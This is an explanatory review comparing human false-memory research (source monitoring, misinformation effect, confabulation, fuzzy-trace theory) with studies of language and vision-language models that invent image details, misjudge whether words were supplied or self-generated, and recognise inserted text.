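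These participants had once known where the information came from. The framework attributes the change to a loss of source information. The memory of struggling to think of an answer faded faster than the answer itself, leaving a scene detailed enough to seem real. But a report after eight weeks does not show that a participant can picture the event. Some may have believed the event was in the film because they remembered talking about it.

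### Asking people for the source

If people report many false details because they confuse their sources, asking them where they learned each detail should reduce the errors. Lindsay and Johnson tested this in 1989 with a method from eyewitness research.

Elizabeth Loftus showed in the 1970s that information given after an event can change what people report about it. In a 1975 experiment, students watched a video of a car accident, and she asked half of them how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn", though the video showed no barn. A week later, 17% of these students said they had seen one, compared with 3% of the others. In a 1977 experiment, she showed people slides of an accident involving a blue car and then gave them a text that called it green. When they picked the car's colour from 30 coloured strips, they tended to choose green or blue-green.

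Loftus first explained this misinformation effect as overwriting, in which new information replaces the original memory. McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985) argued against this with a different test. Participants saw a hammer in a slide, read about a screwdriver, and then chose between a hammer and a wrench. If the screwdriver had replaced the hammer in memory, they should have had to guess. Misled participants chose the hammer 72% of the time, compared with 75% for those who had not been misled. According to Nuest, later work using items that were harder to tell apart, such as different parts of the same lily pond, did find some loss of the original memory.

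Lindsay and Johnson showed people a photograph of four people in a cluttered office, then had them read a text of about 400 words about the scene. For half of the participants, the text also mentioned eight objects that were not in the photograph. Participants then took a memory test on 32 objects. Eight were only in the photograph, eight were in both the photograph and the text, eight were only in the misleading text, and eight were in neither.

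Half of the participants were asked whether each object had been in the photograph, and answered yes or no. Misled participants said "yes" to objects mentioned only in the text more often than the control group, who had read an accurate text. The other half were asked whether each object had been in the photograph, the text, both or neither. On this test, misled participants did not place text-only objects in the photograph more often than the control group did.

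The misled participants evidently still had information about where they had encountered the objects. On the yes/no test they could say "yes" to anything familiar, but the source test made them consider why an object was familiar. Some may also have thought the yes/no question was about what the scene contained, and relied on the text to answer it. In a second experiment, participants were therefore asked whether they remembered *seeing* each object, and the source group no longer received instructions that might have warned them about false items. The results were the same.

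The experiment provides less evidence about what happens to the original memory. The text mentioned objects that were not in the photograph but did not contradict any that were, so the experiment could not test whether reading about a green car damages the memory of a blue one. Experiments that compared recall of contradicted and uncontradicted details have found evidence of both damaged memories and confused sources.

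Other work counts against overwriting as a full explanation. Lindsay and Johnson also found a misinformation effect when people read the misleading text before they saw the picture, so the text could not have replaced a memory of it. In another experiment with the text first, 48 people took the test either in words or in pictures, and the effect appeared only with words. Pictures seem to have helped people retrieve what they had seen.

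### Better memory or a stricter rule?

The main 1989 result has been replicated in older people. In *Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults*, 128 participants looked at a picture and described it in writing, then read an accurate or misleading text and described the scene again. On a surprise yes/no test, misled participants said more often than the control group that objects mentioned only in the text had been in the picture. The groups did not differ in this way on the source test.

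Nuest repeated the experiment with Lindsay and Johnson's photograph and text, but waited a week between them. He also measured how vividly people imagined things, and analysed the 99 participants whose scores were clearly high or low. The table shows how many of the eight text-only objects they placed in the photograph, on average:

| Group | Yes/no test, misleading text | Yes/no test, accurate text | Source test, misleading text | Source test, accurate text |
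|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak imagery | 1.78 | 1.56 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Vivid imagery | 3.33 | 1.91 | 1.71 | 0.83 |

In Nuest's study, the source test clearly reduced the number of objects that people placed in the photograph, including for participants who had read nothing misleading. Nuest concludes that source monitoring prevented the misinformation effect, but the results do not support this well. People with vivid imagery who took the source test still placed about twice as many text-only objects in the photograph if they had read the misleading text. Overall, the misleading text had no statistically significant effect, and its effect did not differ significantly between the tests.

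The source test also reduced correct answers. Participants placed 3.48 of the eight photograph-only objects in the photograph on the yes/no test, but only 2.24 on the source test. Lindsay and Johnson had found a similar drop. They attributed it to a stricter standard, which led people to reject false suggestions but also to think some real memories of the photograph came from the text.

The measures of sensitivity and response bias from signal detection theory can show how much of the change was a stricter standard. For the misled participants, the published averages give the following rough figures:

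| Test | Photograph-only objects placed in photograph | Text-only objects placed in photograph | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 43% | 33% | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Source | 27% | 17% | 0.37 | 0.79 |

Sensitivity (d′) was low on both tests and rose only slightly, while the standard (c) became much stricter. In this replication, asking for sources mostly made people more cautious and did little to help them tell what they had seen from what they had read. The scoring may also exaggerate the drop in errors. Nuest writes that an object counted as seen if a participant marked it "picture". This suggests that "both" did not count, although someone who answers "both" also claims to have seen the object.

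The week's delay was also less of a challenge than it appears, because it came between the photograph and the text, and participants took the test immediately after reading. They had to distinguish a week-old picture from a text they had just finished, which should be fairly easy. A witness who reads a newspaper report the day after a crime and testifies a year later has a harder task, because both memories are old.

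Lindsay (1990) truthfully told participants that anything they remembered from a narrative about some slides was wrong and that they should not report it. They followed the instruction well when the narrative had come two days after the slides, just before the test. When it had come straight after the slides, under conditions similar to those for the slides, they still reported some of its details as things they had seen. Because they were trying to exclude these details, a lenient standard for judging what they had seen is a poor explanation for their errors.

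Zaragoza and Lane (1994) found that people sometimes claimed to have seen suggested details even when a test asked for the source. They made this error more often when the false details had appeared in questions about the event than in a narrative. To answer a question about an event, people have to picture it again, and they may add the suggested detail to that picture.

### Confabulation after brain damage

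Confabulation in patients is often more extreme than any of these errors. The neurologist Armin Schnider described a 58-year-old woman who, after a blood vessel burst in her brain, was convinced that she had to go home and feed her baby. Her child was more than 30 years old by then. Her memories of having a baby and feeding it were real, but they were from decades earlier.

Many such patients have damage to the lower and inner parts of the frontal lobes. *True and False Memories in Children and Adults* (Schacter, Kagan and Leichtman, 1995) compares adults who have frontal-lobe damage with young children. Both groups confabulate, falsely recognise things that are new to them, and show source amnesia, in which they remember a fact but not where they learned it. The comparison is reasonable because the frontal lobes mature slowly, but similar errors can have different causes.

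Johnson and colleagues treat confabulation as a disruption of source monitoring. On this view, patients have much the same false thoughts as other people but fail to check them. A rival view is that the fault lies in retrieval. Remembering an event usually takes a directed search, and a patient who cannot direct the search will recall fragments of other events or general knowledge instead.

Burgess and Shallice (1996) asked healthy people to think aloud while they recalled events from their own lives. They often brought up something wrong, noticed the mistake and corrected it. This suggests that healthy memory depends on a guided search and a later check. A faulty search would produce more errors, and a faulty check would let more of them through, so the final report alone does not show which one failed.

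Schnider and colleagues (1996) proposed a more specific fault. They showed patients a long series of pictures and asked them to point out any that had appeared earlier in the series. Then they showed the pictures again and told the patients to disregard the first round. Patients who confabulated spontaneously and acted on their false beliefs now wrongly identified many more pictures as repeats. Other patients with severe memory loss did not. The confabulating patients could recognise the pictures but could not tell which memories came from the present round.

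This finding can fit either view. A patient may fail to suppress an irrelevant memory before it comes to mind, which is a fault of retrieval, or fail to notice afterwards that it belongs to another occasion, which is a fault of monitoring. The finding probably doesn't apply to all confabulation, because some patients also invent facts about history or well-known stories, where it hardly matters when they learned something.

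### Confused sources or remembered gist?

Another group of theories explains false memories mainly by what people store. In the best known, fuzzy-trace theory, Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna propose that people form two records of an experience at the same time. A verbatim record holds its exact details, such as the particular words on a list, and a gist record holds its meaning, such as "words about sleep". The word "sleep" matches the gist even if it wasn't on the list, so people accept it unless a verbatim memory gives them grounds to reject it.

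The two theories differ on what has to happen for a false memory to form. When people falsely remember the word "sleep", the usual source monitoring explanation is that they thought of it while listening and later mistook the thought for a word they had heard. In fuzzy-trace theory, they need not have thought of it, because a match between the word and the stored gist is enough. Source monitoring also attributes a vivid false memory to sensory details that people imagined or borrowed from other memories, whereas Brainerd and Reyna propose that a very strong gist can produce the feeling of recollection by itself.

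Evidence from word lists supports parts of both accounts. Roediger, Watson and colleagues (2001) found that the best predictor of false recall was how strongly the words on a list bring the missing word to mind, with a correlation of 0.73 across 55 lists. This is what we would expect if people think of the word as they listen. But words that bring "sleep" to mind also tend to share its meaning, so gist could also explain the correlation. Lists of words that only sound alike are better evidence because the words share no theme. After hearing "fat", "that" and "cab", for example, people falsely remember "cat".

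Fuzzy-trace theory predicted, surprisingly, that young children would form fewer false memories from DRM lists than adults do, because they are worse at connecting words by meaning. Brainerd, Reyna and Forrest (2002) found this. In Ackil and Zaragoza's experiment, however, the younger children were *more* likely than adults to believe their own inventions. A general weakness in source monitoring would explain that result but not the one with word lists. Another possible explanation for the word-list result is that related words bring the missing word to mind less readily in children.

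The effect of delay also fits the gist account. McDermott (1996) found that, after two days, people recalled the missing words more often than the words they had heard. If gist lasts longer than exact wording, false memories should outlast true ones. A source monitoring account is also compatible with the result, because sensory detail fades, and without it people have less evidence for judging whether they heard a word.

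For other errors, the theories are less evenly matched. The books in Brewer and Treyens's office fit the gist of an office, so a person could report them without having imagined them in the room. A gist account has more trouble explaining conjunction errors, since "blackbird" does not capture the meaning of "blackmail" and "jailbird". The gist of a film in which a man did not bleed also does not include the place where he was bleeding. The participants who later remembered the wound had invented it themselves, so confusion about its source explains their error more directly.

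## Can models tell what they were given from what they generated?

Language models can sometimes recognise which words in a conversation are their own, but not reliably. Many describe pictures that nobody has given them. People judge the source of a memory partly by its qualities. A model could do something similar if details from an image left a different internal trace from details supplied by general knowledge, and if that difference affected what the model wrote.

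Much of the research so far is about whether models can recognise who wrote a text, which is different from recognising what a statement is based on. A vision-language model writes every word of its description, right or wrong, so recognising the words as its own would not help it separate a colour it detected from one it assumed.

### Words that models copied or made up

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a task designed for people to test six open models: four versions of Google's Gemma 3, and Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. The models saw pairs of related words from the lists that psychologists use to create false memories. Half of the pairs were complete, and the model had to copy the second word. In the other half, the second word was blank and the model had to make one up. The model then had to say whether the second word was "external"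 (supplied) or "internal" (self-generated), and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

In the immediate test, the model judged each pair either in the same reply or two turns later. All six models correctly identified all of their own words. This test is nearly trivial because the prompt is still in the model's context (the text it can read when it answers), so the model only has to check whether the prompt contained a word or a blank. A bias toward answering "internal" may also have helped. When the steps were in separate turns, Gemma 3 12B called all of its own words internal, but also 52% of the supplied words.

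Some mistakes about supplied words began when the model miscopied the word. When Gemma 3 12B had to do everything in one reply, it failed to reproduce the supplied word 63% of the time. Models were much more likely to call a word internal when they had miscopied it. Ranjan and colleagues score that as an error but acknowledge that the question is ill-posed in such cases, since the model did produce the word it wrote.

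In the delayed test, each model went through 10 or 20 word pairs before judging any sources. It then saw only the first word of each pair and had to say whether the second had been supplied or made up. In some conversations, it received feedback on every answer. The table gives average accuracy across the six models, with the sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) calculated from those averages. A positive c means a bias towards answering "external" (supplied).

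| Delayed test | Self-generated words | Supplied words | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 38% | 76% | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| With feedback | 57% | 57% | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Without feedback, most models could barely distinguish supplied words from their own, with d′ close to zero in Ranjan and colleagues' analysis. Most of the difference between the two kinds of word comes from a bias towards answering "external", although Ranjan and colleagues describe it as an advantage for supplied words and relate it to the richer sensory detail of things people have perceived. One version of Gemma 3 27B misjudged every one of its own words in 376 of 400 conversations. Llama 3.3 was the exception, with a d′ of 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20.

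The delay also differed from a delay for a person because the word pairs stayed in the conversation. A model could in principle have looked each one up, so most errors must be failures to use text that was still there. However, the researchers left the context length at the software's default, and if that was too short for the longer conversations, the earliest pairs would have dropped out.

Feedback removed the lean towards "external" but did not raise average accuracy, which was 57% with or without it. After 10 pairs, Llama 3.3's d′ rose from 2.0 to 2.3, while Gemma 3 12B's fell to −0.95, meaning that Gemma tended to give the reverse of the right answer. Feedback also made the models miscopy more of the supplied words.

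In the immediate test, models were generally more confident when they were right. In the delayed test, average confidence in right and wrong answers from the same conversation differed by only 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Confidence depended mainly on which model was answering. The near-zero difference is unsurprising for most of the models, because a model that cannot tell the two kinds of word apart has no basis for being more confident in its right answers.

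Llama 3.3 could tell supplied words from generated ones, but with feedback after 10 pairs, it was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one only about 34% of the time, where 50% is chance. Ranjan and colleagues attribute this to a difference in confidence between the two kinds of word, which implies that Llama was less confident about the kind it judged more accurately. Among supplied words alone, feedback made its confidence a better guide to whether it was right. The experiment recorded only the models' answers, so its results cannot show why feedback had these effects.

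### Answers about images that nobody supplied

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested something more basic: whether a model notices that it has no image at all. The researchers wrote 200 questions about images, in 20 categories, and sent them to models without attaching any images. They counted a reply as a mirage if GPT-5 judged that it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed doubt. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages in over 60% of cases on average.

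Many of the invented details were specific. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas plate, "BYR 3342". When asked what tissue was on a microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle. In medical cases, Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses leaned towards disease, including melanoma and heart attacks, although the prompt in that experiment wrongly stated that there was one attachment.

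The wording of the request strongly affected the mirage rate. Adding an instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised it to between 90% and 100% for most models. Mirages were less common in the companies' own chat apps, but adding a line stating that the message had an attachment brought them back. A mention of an image is evidently enough to make the models respond as if there is one. The measure is a little crude, because a refusal for another reason, such as privacy, would also count as a mirage.

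Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. Some of that accuracy comes from lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Subtracting 20 points from both scores to allow for random guessing lowers that share to 57%.

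The rest probably comes from clues in the questions. The researchers trained a small text-only model on questions and answers about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On questions held back from training, it outscored leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10%. Because a model can score this well without the images, a high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a model's answers are based on them.

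Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 23% of MicroVQA, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on those questions with the images fell to 15.4%. Accuracy can fall below chance here because GPT-5.1 had got all the remaining questions wrong without the image, so it was wrong again whenever it repeated its answer. The filter probably removed too many questions, since three models guessing at random among five options would eliminate about half of the questions that need the image.

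### What changes when a model knows there is no image?

In a further experiment, Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it for its best guess and its reason. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. Across the 30 academic subjects in MMMU-Pro, accuracy was lower with this notice in 23, higher in five and the same in two.

They suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the question when it is told that the image is missing, but otherwise describes an image that would fit and in doing so uses subtler patterns in the benchmark.

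The contrast shows that GPT-5.1 responds to information about the source of its evidence when given it in words, but not that the model had noticed the missing image by itself or formed anything like a mental picture. The notice also invited a guess, asked for a reason and contradicted the earlier instruction to answer from the image, and any of these could have lowered accuracy. A fairer comparison would include one prompt that mentions the missing image without inviting a guess, and another that invites a guess without mentioning the image. The result also comes from a single model and a single wording.

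Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages, in which the model invents the input, from hallucinations, in which the input is real but the model fills in unsupported details. Partial confabulation is a hallucination by this definition, so a 60% mirage rate does not estimate how often models invent details of real photographs.

### Training models to decline

Later studies confirm that the problem is widespread. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) found mirage rates of 57% to 75% in 14 models, on nearly 20,000 samples that included blank and unrelated images. A separate image encoder that checked whether the picture matched the question cut the rate to 7.5%. That check does not use the model's internal states, so its success is not evidence that the model could have made the same judgement.

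Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way models learn. Let Q be a question, V the image and A the answer, and let H measure how uncertain the answer is. For ideal models under ordinary training,

loss without using the image − loss using the image = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V).

The right side is the amount of information the image adds once the question is known. If it is small, training does little to make a model use the image. Suppose an object has one of two colours, and the image always shows clearly which. Using the image lowers the average loss by 0.69 nats if the colours are equally common, but by only 0.33 if one of them occurs 90% of the time. Ordinary training data also contain no examples of missing or unsuitable images, so the model isn't taught how to respond in those cases.

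Ahmed and colleagues therefore trained models on each question with four images: the right one, a blank one, a wrong one of the same type (such as another patient's X-ray) and a wrong one of a different type. The target answer for the last three was to decline. Across 15 versions of ten open models, training reduced the mirage rate on unsuitable images from 45–88% to 3–18%. Mirages about blank images disappeared. Most of the remaining mirages involved wrong images of the same type, the cases human raters also disagreed about most often.

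In four runs with the same model, the training also led it to wrongly decline between 3.5% and 25% of questions about suitable images. General training in refusing did not have the same benefit, so the benefit seems to come from the unsuitable images. These models learned to judge whether a whole image fits a question, which is easier than noticing that one detail has no support in an image that does fit.

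### Looking for the source inside a model

If a model internally records where an answer came from, researchers may be able to find that record even when the answer doesn't reveal it. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for such a record in two open vision-language models while they answered questions with the image present. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors.

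To train one, they needed to label answers as grounded or ungrounded. They labelled an answer ungrounded, or a "mirage", if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and grounded if the model said it could not answer without the image. To limit the influence of the topic, they rephrased each question four times and looked for cases in which one version was labelled a mirage and another grounded.

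A linear probe was right on 57% to 75% of these matched cases, depending on the model and benchmark, where chance is 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the answers scored between 45% and 67%. On some benchmarks, the probe beat the classifier by only one to three percentage points.

The labels also have problems. A model may read "no fracture" correctly from an X-ray and also guess "no fracture" without it, so a grounded answer gets the mirage label. The other label depends entirely on what the model does without the image, so the probe may have learned which question phrasings lead to a refusal when the image is missing. The comparison with answer wording does not rule this out, because it leaves out the wording of the questions.

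Ben-Levi and colleagues got much higher accuracy, up to 97%, from probes trained on the difference between the model's internal vectors with and without the image. But the vectors cover the model's reply as well as the question. If the run without the image included its own reply, as the method seems to imply, the difference would partly reflect whether that reply was a refusal, which is the criterion the researchers used to assign the labels.

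They hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text. In the other, it forms false visual content internally and answers from that. Their evidence is that probes worked best on radiology questions, whose wording gives few clues to the answer. They found no sign of mirages in the image encoder or the layer that connects it to the language model, so any false visual content would have to form later, in the language model.

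A related method for text models takes its name from human reality monitoring. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, consider a model that receives a document it has already seen in training. If it then repeats a fact from the document, the output does not show whether it read the fact or remembered it. They compared the model's internal vectors with and without the document:

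shift at layer ℓ = (h_with − h_without) · v

Here the h's are the vectors at that layer and v is a chosen direction. A classifier using these shifts could distinguish passages that were in the training data from those that were not, with an area under the ROC curve of 71% to 95% in nine models.

Yu and colleagues state that this does not identify the source of any single answer. A model that has seen a document could have remembered the fact, but it may still have read it from the prompt. The classifier may also have partly detected the age of the text, because one set of Wikipedia passages dated from before March 2017 and the other from after February 2018. The signal collapsed on another set of Wikipedia passages.

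### Do models recognise inserted text?

Developers can write part of a model's reply for it, which is called prefilling, and then ask the model whether it meant to say it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tried this with Anthropic's Claude models. He showed a model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether the word was intended or an accident, the model usually called it an accident.

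He next added a vector representing "bread" to the model's internal state at a point before the forced reply. The model then often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for saying it. Adding the vector after the reply did not have this effect. The model's judgement therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on rereading the conversation. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

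In another of Lindsey's experiments, models had to copy out a sentence and name the word they were "thinking" about while he added the vector for an unrelated word. All of the models did both correctly more often than chance. This comes close to separating what was supplied from what arose internally, although the "thought" was artificial and the result depended on the wording of the prompt. When he asked openly whether a model noticed an inserted thought, Opus 4.1 detected and named it only about 20% of the time, even with the best settings.

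Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found moderate detection rates with no false alarms, and they trace the ability largely to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with large open models. The models often detected that something had been inserted but could not identify it, and they tended to name a common, concrete thing instead, an error with the same form as partial confabulation.

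Newer models sometimes recognise inserted text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two options, such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept the questions on which a model always made the same choice. They then inserted text that argued for the opposite choice. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9% and 35% of these insertions as not its own, depending on where the text was inserted, and never disowned text it had written. With prompts designed to help it, the rate rose to 95% for text inserted into its reasoning.

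The models relied on several cues. An unfamiliar style made them more likely to say the text was not theirs, while an unfamiliar opinion made them more likely to return to their usual choice. On records of programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini models were more likely to claim work that had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work, which shows a response bias rather than good recognition. Models also detected some insertions from hidden formatting tags. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so these rates may be out of date.

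Models also react to their own text without being asked about it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

A low H means the model strongly favours a few tokens. The researchers had five large chat models read answers to the same 20 prompts, written by themselves and by one another. Every model had a lower H when reading its own answers. The difference was close to zero in models with about two billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. Part of the effect comes from an internal signal of how surprising the latest token is. Models use a different mechanism when they explicitly report that someone has inserted text.

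A check based on surprise would do little to catch invented details, because a detail such as the usual colour of a bird or a jacket is what the model would have predicted. The word "bread" stands out because nothing led up to it. When Lindsey made "bread" fit the model's earlier state, the model accepted it.

### How to test single details of a real image

None of these studies tests whether a model can tell where one detail of a real image came from. Ranjan and colleagues ask about the authorship of single words, Ahmed and colleagues ask whether a whole image is suitable, and Ben-Levi and colleagues label entire answers. The grey-image tests of colours and materials deal with single attributes, but they measure what the model expects, not whether it can identify a source.

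A direct test could use photographs of staged scenes, so that researchers have a full record of what is there. Each photograph would show some details and hide others, such as the colour of the shoes on a man standing behind a low wall. The model would describe the scene, answer questions about any details it left out, and then label each detail as visible in the picture or assumed.

The scenes should produce details of all four kinds in this table:

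| Source of the detail | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The image | The van is blue and the model calls it blue | The jacket is navy and the model sees it as black |
| Expectation | The hidden shoes are black and the model guesses black | The hidden shoes are brown and the model guesses black |

If the test left out lucky guesses and misperceptions, a model could do well just by judging which details are likely to be true. A model that tracks sources should say "assumed" about the black shoes even when the guess is right, and "visible" about the jacket even though the colour is wrong.

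A visible detail can still come from expectation, so researchers would also need to check what each word depended on. They could change only that detail in the photograph, keep the earlier words of the description fixed, and calculate

dependence = log p(word | original image) − log p(word | altered image).

If the model gives "blue" a probability of 80% for the original van and 10% after the van is repainted green, the dependence is log 8, or about 2.1. If the probability only falls from 80% to 75%, the dependence is less than 0.1, and the colour probably did not come from the van. Repainting a second vehicle as well would show whether the model took the colour from that vehicle.

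The score would be d′, calculated from the hit rate (the share of image-based details that the model calls visible) and the false-yes rate (the share of assumed details that it calls visible). Researchers should calculate it separately for right and wrong details.

As in the immediate word-pair test, a model that still has the picture could check the description against it. Researchers could test whether the model keeps any record of the source by blocking attention to the image vectors after the description is finished, while leaving the description's internal vectors in place. They could also give the photograph and the finished description to a second model. If the second model identified the sources just as well, the first would not need a record of how it produced the description. If the first model, with the image blocked, did better than a model given only the description's text, that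 would be good evidence that it keeps such a record.

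## How well does the human account explain model errors?

Research on human memory explains invented details mainly as failures of source monitoring, in which people mistake something they thought of for something they saw, or as reconstruction, in which they rebuild a scene from fragments and general knowledge. Reconstruction correctly predicts some model errors, especially wrong counts. The evidence for source monitoring is weaker because most of its predictions would also hold if models misperceived the image or guessed.

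### The predictions one by one

| Explanation | Prediction | Do models fit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Source monitoring | Invented details resemble perceived ones | Mostly |
| Source monitoring | Asking about the source reduces errors | Untested for details of images |
| Source monitoring | Demanding details increases errors | Yes |
| Reconstruction | Errors follow expectation | Yes for counts, weakly for colours, not for materials |
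| Reconstruction | Errors follow the gist | Sometimes, but much less than in people |

People confuse imagined things with real ones because the two can leave similar traces in memory. Invented and correct details also look much alike inside a model. In Lee and colleagues' study of long captions, the probability LLaVA-NeXT assigned to an object's name distinguished invented objects from real ones only slightly better than chance. But this similarity isn't evidence for source monitoring in particular, since a misperceived colour would also resemble a correctly perceived one.

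A stronger test would try to replicate in models the finding that people with vivid imagery make more of these mistakes. Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" comes closest. Claude models more often accepted a word they had not chosen if he had first added its vector to their internal state. However, the experiment tested models' judgments about whether they had meant to write a word, not whether they had seen something.

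Asking people where they learned each detail reduced their false reports, although in Nuest's replication it mostly made them more cautious. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on a model's description of an image. Ranjan and colleagues found that most models could barely tell supplied words from their own after a delay, which suggests that source questions might not help much. LLaVA-NeXT did much better at flagging invented objects when researchers asked about each one separately. But those questions let the model check the picture again, which people in the memory experiments could not do.

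Asking models for details clearly makes them less accurate. In Khayatan and colleagues' tests, models were much worse at rejecting an absent object when asked about its details than when asked whether it was there. Almost any theory would predict this, because a respondent who has to answer without evidence can only guess.

The source-monitoring account makes a more distinctive prediction, that people can later mistake their own inventions for things they saw. Ackil and Zaragoza's participants came to believe some of their own inventions within a week. To test for this in a model, researchers could make it invent a detail of a picture, change the subject for a while, and then ask whether the picture shows that detail. In a control condition, the user would supply the same false detail. If the model accepted its own inventions more often than the user's, that would suggest it had confused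 their source.

The evidence for reconstruction depends on the type of detail. When models miscounted the parts of altered animals and objects, they mostly gave the usual number. Their expectations were only moderately related to which wrong colours they accepted, and hardly related to their errors about materials.

### Do models fall for the word-list illusion?

The word lists that lead people to falsely remember hearing "sleep" are also a simple test of whether models confuse a list's gist with its contents, but two 2025 studies reached opposite conclusions.

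In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) tested six open models. They put all the lists in the first message of a conversation, then asked about one word at a time, using 30 versions of the prompt. They concluded that larger models are not susceptible to the illusion, probably because models store information more reliably than human short-term memory does.

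Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 eight lists of 15 words, then tested it on 48 words. They described the results as highly consistent with the illusion in people. The table compares the two studies' results with Roediger and McDermott's results for people. "Missing words" are words, like "sleep", that the lists bring to mind but don't contain.

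| Study | Respondent | Missing words accepted | Other unstudied words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Langis and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| de Langis and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% |
| de Langis and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% |
| de Langis and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% |
| de Langis and colleagues | Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| de Langis and colleagues | Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |
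| Cao and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B | 0% | Not given |
| Roediger and McDermott | People | 72–81% | 11% |

The studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. GPT-4.1 accepted missing words about six percentage points more often than other unstudied words, while for people the gap was 61 to 70 points. Cao and colleagues treated any gap as a sign of the illusion, whereas de Langis and colleagues compared their models with the human error rate. Qwen2 7B made the most errors, but it accepted unrelated words as often as missing ones, so its errors reflected a general bias towards answering "yes" rather than a false memory.

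In both studies, the word lists stayed in the conversation, so a model could check whether "sleep" was there, whereas people have to rely on memory. Researchers could make the task more comparable by training a model on the lists and then testing it without them in the conversation.

Differences between the two tasks may explain the rest. Cao and colleagues told the models to act as participants in a memory experiment, and GPT-4.1 may have imitated the mistakes people are known to make. It could also have recognised the lists, which psychologists have used for decades. New lists and a neutral prompt would help rule out both possibilities.

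The test also has only eight missing words, so an error rate of 11.4% is about one error per test. The two small models took each test only once, so their perfect scores are weak evidence. A model that accepted 6.8% of missing words, as Llama 3.1 8B did in the other study, would still have a 57% chance of rejecting all eight if its errors were independent.

### Real parts in new pairs

Another of Cao and colleagues' experiments is closer to partial confabulation. GPT-4.1 read 32 facts, each placing a person in a location, and then had to distinguish them from new pairings of the same people and locations. Its accuracy fell from 99.1% when each person and location appeared in one fact to 91.5% when each appeared in two. The errors resemble those of people who study "blackmail" and "jailbird" and then remember "blackbird".

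In a longer test with made-up names for objects and locations, the model recognised at least 97% of the true pairs, whether each name had appeared in one pair or in 20. The share of new pairings it wrongly accepted rose from 17% when each name had appeared in one pair to 53% when each had appeared in 20. The higher figure is hard to interpret because the model had already read 400 true pairs, which is every possible pairing of 20 objects and 20 locations. No new pairings should have been left, so the researchers must have made the false pairs differently from how they describe.

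Another result from the same test isn't affected by this problem. As the conversation grew longer, the model continued to recognise true pairs, but the share of false pairs it accepted rose from 12.7% to 64.9%, even though easy and hard pairs came in random order.

This pattern does not fit every theory of human memory. In a well-known theory called ACT-R, the strength of the link between a cue j and a memory i is

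Sⱼᵢ = S − ln(fanⱼ),

where S is the maximum strength and fanⱼ is the number of memories connected to the cue. If an object appears in more facts, each of those facts should become harder to recognise. But GPT-4.1's evidence for true pairs, measured as the log of the odds it gave to "old" over "new", rose from 6.6 to 8.3 as the number of facts per object increased.

The result better fits global matching theories, in which a pair seems familiar if its parts have appeared often, whether or not they appeared together. Cao and colleagues caution that similar behaviour does not show that people and models share a mechanism, because quite different theories can predict the same errors.

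All these tests use short lists or simple facts. In *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation*, Šardi and Repovš (2025) propose a test for people and models that would draw on long-term memory and use misleading cues that respondents have to check. They have not yet reported results.

### Similar meanings are not memories

A much simpler system can also produce the word-list illusion. A text embedding is a vector that represents the meaning of a word or passage, so texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

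cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to 24 word lists, using a standard embedding model without further training. They counted a word as a false memory if its similarity to the studied words was above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.82, which excluded all the unrelated words, 14 of the 24 missing words (58.3%) counted as false memories. The researchers compare this with a human rate of about 55% and conclude that people and artificial systems make such errors for the same reason.

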